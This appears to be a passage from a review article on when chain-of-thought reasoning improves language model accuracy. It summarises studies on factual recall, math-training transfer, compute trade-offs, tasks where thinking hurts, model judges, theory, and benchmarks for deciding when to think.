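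Training seems to make the gains more reliable. With trained thinking, models were more likely to get a question right at least once in eight attempts, and to get it right nearly every time. With prompted CoT, the three larger Gemma models were also more likely to be right at least once, but less likely to be right consistently. Their chains of thought seem to have made their guesses more varied without much improving their recall of the fact. GPT-4.1 improved modestly on both measures. The models differ in size and training data as well as in their kind of CoT, and Calderon and colleagues call the pattern "suggestive but not conclusive".

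Training a model to reason doesn't always beat training it to answer directly. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) asked models which of two research ideas would score better on a given benchmark, a judgement with no agreed formal procedure. A model with 8 billion parameters reached 77.1% after training on the correct choices alone. The best version trained to reason first, partly by reinforcement learning, reached 71.35%, though it could also justify its choices. GPT-5, with no special training, got 61.1%.

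This fits the 2024 view that CoT adds little to this kind of judgement, but it is only one task, and the two versions also differed in their training data. The direct version was trained on over 10,000 labelled pairs, while the reasoning version started with a much smaller set of written explanations. The untrained small models scored about 30% or less, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so their results are hard to interpret.

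### Does training on math help elsewhere?

Lambert's prediction was about training, so another way to test it is to train a model to reason about math alone and see whether it gets better at other things. This doesn't measure the gain from CoT, because the model may write a chain of thought both before and after training.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started with Qwen3-14B-Base, which had learned to predict text but had no training as an assistant. They gave it about 47,000 math examples in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The other way was reinforcement learning, with a reward for right final answers. They then tested each version on math, on other reasoning (science, medicine, code and planning), and on four tasks that they classed as non-reasoning.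 These are the average scores in percent:

| Training on math | Math | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitating Qwen3-32B in thinking mode | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Imitating Qwen3-32B in non-thinking mode | 32.3 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The "other reasoning" column averages the four individual scores that Huan and colleagues report. Their own average for reinforcement learning, 60.0, does not match those scores.

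Reinforcement learning on math raised the average score on non-reasoning tasks by 7.5 points, while imitation lowered it by 24.6 or 16.7. About three fifths of the gain came from CoQA, which asks questions about a passage in conversation. The original model scored only 10% on CoQA, possibly because it didn't know how to format its answers. MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, is more relevant to the 2024 findings. The score on it rose from 67.7% to 74.0%, which is a real sign of transfer, but the original model again had no assistant training.

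Imitation seems to do damage because it changes the model too much. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, reinforcement learning had noticeably changed the model's preferences at 14 tokens in the reply, and imitation at 158, including many cases of "Wait" and "Hmm". The 2026 conference abstract of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* refines this explanation by attributing transfer to on-policy training, in which the model learns from text it wrote itself, whether through reinforcement learning or supervised training. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports a similar contrast after math-only training, but adds that even with reinforcement learning the gains outside math "remain limited".

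Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. Models trained on math, code or both improved by an average of 11.1 points on math and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 on a group of tests in law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. Hu and colleagues describe the tests in this last group as lacking a fixed sequence of logical steps, which is close to what the 2024 paper called soft reasoning.

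They also trained a small model that had already learned to reason by imitating R1. Reinforcement learning on 40,000 math problems raised its math scores by 3.1 points and lowered its average on the other tests by 1.8. Oddly, training on knowledge questions improved its math scores but not its scores on the knowledge tests.

The studies started from different models, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Huan and colleagues began with a model that had never been trained as an assistant, so even math training could teach it general habits such as giving an answer in the expected form. Hu and colleagues avoided such models, and their main experiment used one that could already reason. When they repeated the math training on Llama 3.2 3B, an ordinary assistant model, its average score outside math rose by 1.4 points, although that average includes code, where math training tends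 to help.

The choice of tests matters too. Huan and colleagues found their largest non-reasoning gain on questions about a passage, while Hu and colleagues tested professional knowledge. On HeadQA, Huan and colleagues' medical test, reinforcement learning on math raised the score only from 37.6% to 40.2%, much closer to what Hu and colleagues found.

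## Where does extra computation at answer time pay off?

Sprague and colleagues advised using CoT selectively and argued for comparing it with direct answering at equal computation. Both points matter more for reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens before a short answer. Even where thinking raises accuracy, using the same computation another way, such as running a larger model, might raise it more.

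### A longer answer or a larger model

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) compared those two options in *When Does Reasoning Matter?*. They had Qwen3-235B, a large open model with a thinking mode, answer about 1.6 million questions twice, once with thinking and once without. They then trained smaller "student" models to imitate one set of answers or the other. Imitating the non-thinking answers is ordinary instruction tuning. The students were five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, with no earlier training as assistants. Each pair of students had the same starting point, teacher and questions, so a gap in accuracy should come from the style of answer. However, the thinking answers were longer, which gave those students more text to learn from.

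The 12 tests covered math and general tasks, some multiple-choice and some open-ended. On math and on open-ended general tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, the 3-billion-parameter student trained to reason matched or nearly matched the 14-billion-parameter student trained with instruction tuning. On general multiple-choice tests, such as the commonsense test WinoGrande, the gains from reasoning were small or inconsistent, and instruction tuning remained competitive below 1.5 billion parameters.

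The multiple-choice results repeat the 2024 pattern, but the open-ended results also show gains outside math. This fits the studies of factual recall, where thinking helped when models had to produce an answer themselves.

Reasoning also takes more compute. The compute needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so the 14-billion-parameter student uses about 4.7 times as much per token as the 3-billion-parameter student. If the smaller student matches the larger one by reasoning, it saves compute only when its answers are less than about 4.7 times as long. Reasoning often lengthens answers by about that factor. Qwen3-8B, for example, wrote 4.6 times as many tokens in thinking mode on MATH500 and 5.5 times as many on GPQA.

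Boizard and colleagues counted the computation used in both training and answering. Instruction tuning was on the Pareto frontier, meaning no other option in the comparison gave higher accuracy for the same computation or less. At most levels of computation, a larger instruction-tuned model was a better choice than a reasoning model. Reasoning became worthwhile once instruction-tuned models had stopped improving much with size. The revised paper, retitled *Scale or Reason?*, gives more exact conditions. Reasoning reached the frontier only on open-ended tasks, whatever their subject, and only in models with at least 7 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote long answers when they failed, which used more computation without raising accuracy.

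The study's findings may not hold for the largest models. No student model had more than 14 billion parameters, and none was trained with reinforcement learning. Someone who already uses the largest model available can't gain accuracy by switching to a larger one. Qwen3 usually shows some working even in non-thinking mode, so the study probably compares long reasoning with short reasoning more than with direct answering.

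### What a prompt can add

Changing the prompt can improve direct answering with almost no extra computation. *Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) prompted 13 models to answer first and then justify the answer. Software can stop the output after the answer, so the model doesn't have to write the justification. Accuracy rose in about 85% of 117 combinations of model and test.

The average relative improvement of 15.6% makes the gains sound larger than they were. Llama 3.1 8B's rise from 1.44% to 2.88% on one math competition, for example, counts as a 100% improvement. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B rose from 34.3% to 35.8%, a tiny fraction of what CoT added for GPT-4o in the 2024 experiments. The trick is no substitute for CoT on math. But on tests where CoT adds only a point or two, a slightly better direct prompt may add as much, which supports Sprague and colleagues' argument about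 fair comparisons.

Telling a model to think step by step helps less if the model already reasons. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested this instruction in 2025. Reasoning models gained little or no accuracy and took considerably more time and tokens, and the researchers concluded that the gain may not justify the extra processing time. Non-reasoning models improved slightly on average, but their answers also varied more, and they sometimes missed questions they would otherwise have got right. Many of the recent ones worked step by step anyway, so the instruction changed little for them. The study tested only the added instruction, so the chain of thought that reasoning models are trained to produce could still help a great deal.

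### Tasks where thinking hurts

In October 2024, a month after "To CoT or not to CoT?", Liu, Geng and colleagues published *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, which used psychology research to look for tasks on which CoT lowers accuracy. They chose six tasks on which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. CoT also hurt models on three of them: picking up a hidden statistical pattern, recognising images such as faces, and learning categories that have exceptions. In a typical hidden-pattern task, people see strings of letters that follow an unstated grammar and then judge whether new strings fit. They do this well by intuition but worse when they have to explain themselves.

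On the other three tasks, CoT left the models' accuracy unchanged or raised it. Liu and colleagues had expected this, because they attributed people's failures on those tasks to limits that models don't share. Comparing models with people is therefore useful only with some theory of why people fail.

The largest drop reported in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* is 36.3 points, for o1-preview compared with GPT-4o answering directly. Like OpenAI's comparisons of these two models, this one doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) shows that such comparisons can mislead. It found large drops in a conversational quality it calls warm restraint when it compared reasoning models with separately trained chat models. But when it switched thinking on and off in the same model, none of 11 models got significantly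 worse with thinking on, and three got better.

Losing an intuitive pattern can also be useful. If tests of implicit social bias depend on the same kind of statistical learning, reasoning should change their results too. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this and found that reasoning cut measured bias by up to 91% in some settings, though it also found limits to the statistical-learning explanation.

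More recent models can still do worse with thinking on. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, gave eight open models simple tasks about the characters in a string. One was to say whether a string is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same in both directions. These are the results for Qwen3.6-27B:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Non-thinking (%) | Thinking (%) | Difference (points) |
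|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 95.5 | 3.6 |
| One | 89.9 | 81.9 | −8.0 |
| Four | 95.2 | 88.6 | −6.6 |

With four examples, the model recognised about 91% of the palindromes in non-thinking mode and only 77% in thinking mode. A one-line program can check for a palindrome, so this is a symbolic task and, based on the 2024 findings, thinking should have helped. The examples showed bare answers, which may have led the model to cut its thinking short, but the experiment didn't test this. Thinking did help when there were no examples, and it made almost no difference for Gemma4-31B on the four easiest tasks. The result is a reason to test a model on the intended task and prompt, but it doesn't show that thinking is generally bad for character-level tasks.

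Thinking can also keep a model from using a better tool. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a system in which one model calls tools for search and code. In one kind of failure, the model did a calculation in its chain of thought, got it wrong and never called the code tool, which it used correctly with thinking off. The 2024 advice was to hand such symbolic work to a solver. In another kind of failure, the model reasoned that a document was unavailable and never searched for it. The paper gives these as examples, without an estimate of how common such failures are.

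Even on tasks where reasoning helps, too much of it can lower accuracy. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy usually rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. Part of the fall may occur because models write more on questions they can't solve.

### Difficulty and subject

Developers often use language models as judges, to decide which of two responses is better. This has little to do with arithmetic in most cases, so it is a useful test of whether thinking helps elsewhere. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran three small Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. They used RewardBench, which has both ordinary chat comparisons and hard ones where the difference is subtle. The table shows the accuracy of each model without and with thinking:

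| Model | Ordinary chat (%) | Gain (points) | Hard chat (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 19.1 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 6.6 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 1.0 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 18.7 |

For the largest model, thinking added almost nothing on ordinary comparisons but helped a great deal on hard ones. The smallest model showed the opposite pattern because the hard comparisons were beyond it with or without thinking. The benefit seems to depend on how hard a question is for the particular model. Thinking helps most with questions the model can't answer reliably but that are within its reach.

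The benefit of thinking still depends on the subject, however. In RewardBench's math and code category, the 4B model scored 77.1% without thinking and 96.1% with it. Thinking removed 83% of its errors there, compared with 47% on hard chat, even though the math and code comparisons were easier for the model. On safety questions, thinking raised the score from 84.2% to 87.7%, but a written checklist of what makes a good response raised it to 95.3%. When the task is to apply a policy, stating the policy may be better than adding more thinking.

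Thinking also added fairly little computation for the judges. Averaged over the four categories, it raised the 4B model's accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times the computation, while seven worked examples raised accuracy by 4.5 points and used 8.2 times as much. Thinking probably adds little because a judge has to read two full responses either way.

Extra computation doesn't always help much on hard problems. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) tested 35 models on 201 Japanese riddles. Reasoning models solved more of them than other models did, but still only about 19%, compared with about 9%. Newer models also did better, which may explain part of the difference.

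More reasoning also doesn't correct some mistakes, such as a bad premise that the model accepts at the start. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models a graduate economics exam with and without a red herring. Reasoning models scored higher overall, but their reasoning gave them no detectable protection against the red herring. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, gave sources with spurious numbers almost the same weight as sources with a plausible method, whether thinking was on or off.

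### What theory adds

In *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, Wang, Dong and Lei (2026) ask which property of a task produces the uneven gains that Sprague and colleagues found. They describe a problem as a Markov chain, a series of *T* steps that each lead from one state to the next with fixed probabilities. The model sees examples in its prompt and predicts whatever outcome it has seen most often. Each example shows every step with CoT, but only the start and end without it.

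The main condition is that all the steps follow the same rule. An example with *T* steps then gives *T* observations of that rule, so the model needs roughly *T* times fewer examples. If every step follows a different rule, each example gives only one observation of each rule, and this reduction disappears.

Noise also affects the number of examples needed, which grows with 1/margin², where the margin is the probability of the most likely outcome minus that of the next most likely. The margin is measured over the whole series of steps for direct answering and over a single step for CoT.

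Suppose there are two states and three steps, and each step keeps the current state with probability 0.8 and switches it with probability 0.2:

- **Direct answering:** After three steps, the chance of being in the original state is 0.608 (no switches, 0.512, plus exactly two, 0.096). The margin is 0.608 − 0.392 = 0.216, and 1/0.216² is about 21.4.
- **CoT, if the model must learn each step separately:** The margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and 1/0.6² is about 2.8.
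- **CoT, if the model can treat the steps as one rule:** Each example counts three times, which brings 2.8 down to about 0.9.

These numbers are only relative, because they leave out constants and terms for how well the examples cover the states. In this case, clearer steps reduce the number of examples needed almost eightfold and repetition reduces it only threefold, so CoT can help a lot even when the rules differ. CoT can also do worse than direct answering. Wang, Dong and Lei give a two-step case in which the least clear step has a margin of 0.2 and the whole series has a margin of 0.28. By the same calculation, CoT needs about twice as many examples as direct answering there.

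The theory plausibly explains why arithmetic benefits from CoT, since long addition repeats one rule for carrying digits, while a question that links several facts may need a different relation at each step. But the theory concerns what a model learns from examples in its prompt, and in the 2024 experiments CoT improved math performance even without examples. It must therefore be missing a large part of the explanation, and it explains little about models that learned their reasoning steps in training.

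*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves limits that apply to any transformer, however it was trained. One pass through a transformer's layers allows only a fixed number of sequential operations, and each token of a chain of thought adds another pass. The paper defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy possible with a fixed number of passes. Some tasks, such as tracking five objects through many rearrangements, need more dependent steps as the input gets longer. When the input for that task is long enough, a model without a chain of thought can do no better than guess, and replacing the chain with meaningless text doesn't help.

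Small transformers that learned to write out each intermediate arrangement solved the task at every length tested, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased that text. Erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models on MATH-500 and AIME by 52 to 82 points.

This theory can also explain why meaningless filler helped Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts. Recalling a fact needn't involve a long series of dependent steps, so the limit doesn't apply. Whether a task requires such a series may be a better guide to where extra computation helps than whether the task is symbolic. But the ceilings of ordinary tests such as MATH-500 are unknown, so the theory can't yet predict the gain on a particular question.

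### Choosing when to think

Developers have several ways to limit thinking to the questions that need it. They can let users choose, through a thinking switch or an effort setting. They can add a router that sends each question to a thinking or a non-thinking model. Or they can train one model to decide when to think, for example by rewarding correct answers more when they are short. This last approach is difficult. When Boizard and colleagues trained student models on a mixture of thinking and non-thinking answers, the models kept their answers short until about half the examples contained reasoning, then switched abruptly to reasoning by default.

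*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models choose when to think at length. The easy half of the test has 1,327 general questions and 133 simple math problems. One of them is how long a one-metre steel rod is in centimetres. A correct answer earns one point if the model wrote no thinking tokens, and the credit falls steadily to zero at 1,000 tokens, so a correct answer with 250 tokens earns three quarters of a point. The hard half has 550 puzzles and 60 competition math problems, scored only on accuracy. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the scores on the two halves, which stays low if either one is low.

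| Model | Accuracy on easy half (%) | Thinking tokens on easy half | Score on easy half | Score on hard half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.5 | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.1 | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 99.3 | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, non-thinking | 97.4 | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 98.3 | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 |
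| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking | 96.9 | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9 | 31.7 |

OpenAI's o3 had the best overall score of the 33 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier. Qwen3-235B would score 70.5 overall and Claude Sonnet 4 would score 72.9 if a router sent every easy question to the non-thinking mode and every hard one to the thinking mode. Aggarwal and colleagues tried routers, special prompts and changes to training, but these often raised scores on one half of the test while lowering them on the other.

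The scores depend heavily on how the test counts and weighs thinking tokens. With thinking on, Claude Sonnet 4 made about 73% fewer errors on the easy questions, which might be worth 706 tokens to someone who needs to avoid mistakes. The test also counts only tokens marked as thinking, so a model can reason in its visible answer without lowering its score. The hard puzzles can't show which subjects benefit from thinking, because Aggarwal and colleagues kept only puzzle types on which a small thinking model beat a much larger non-thinking one by more than 10 points. For the easy half, they kept general questions only if another model answered them correctly in all eight attempts. Everyday questions often fall between those extremes, where it is harder to predict whether thinking will help.
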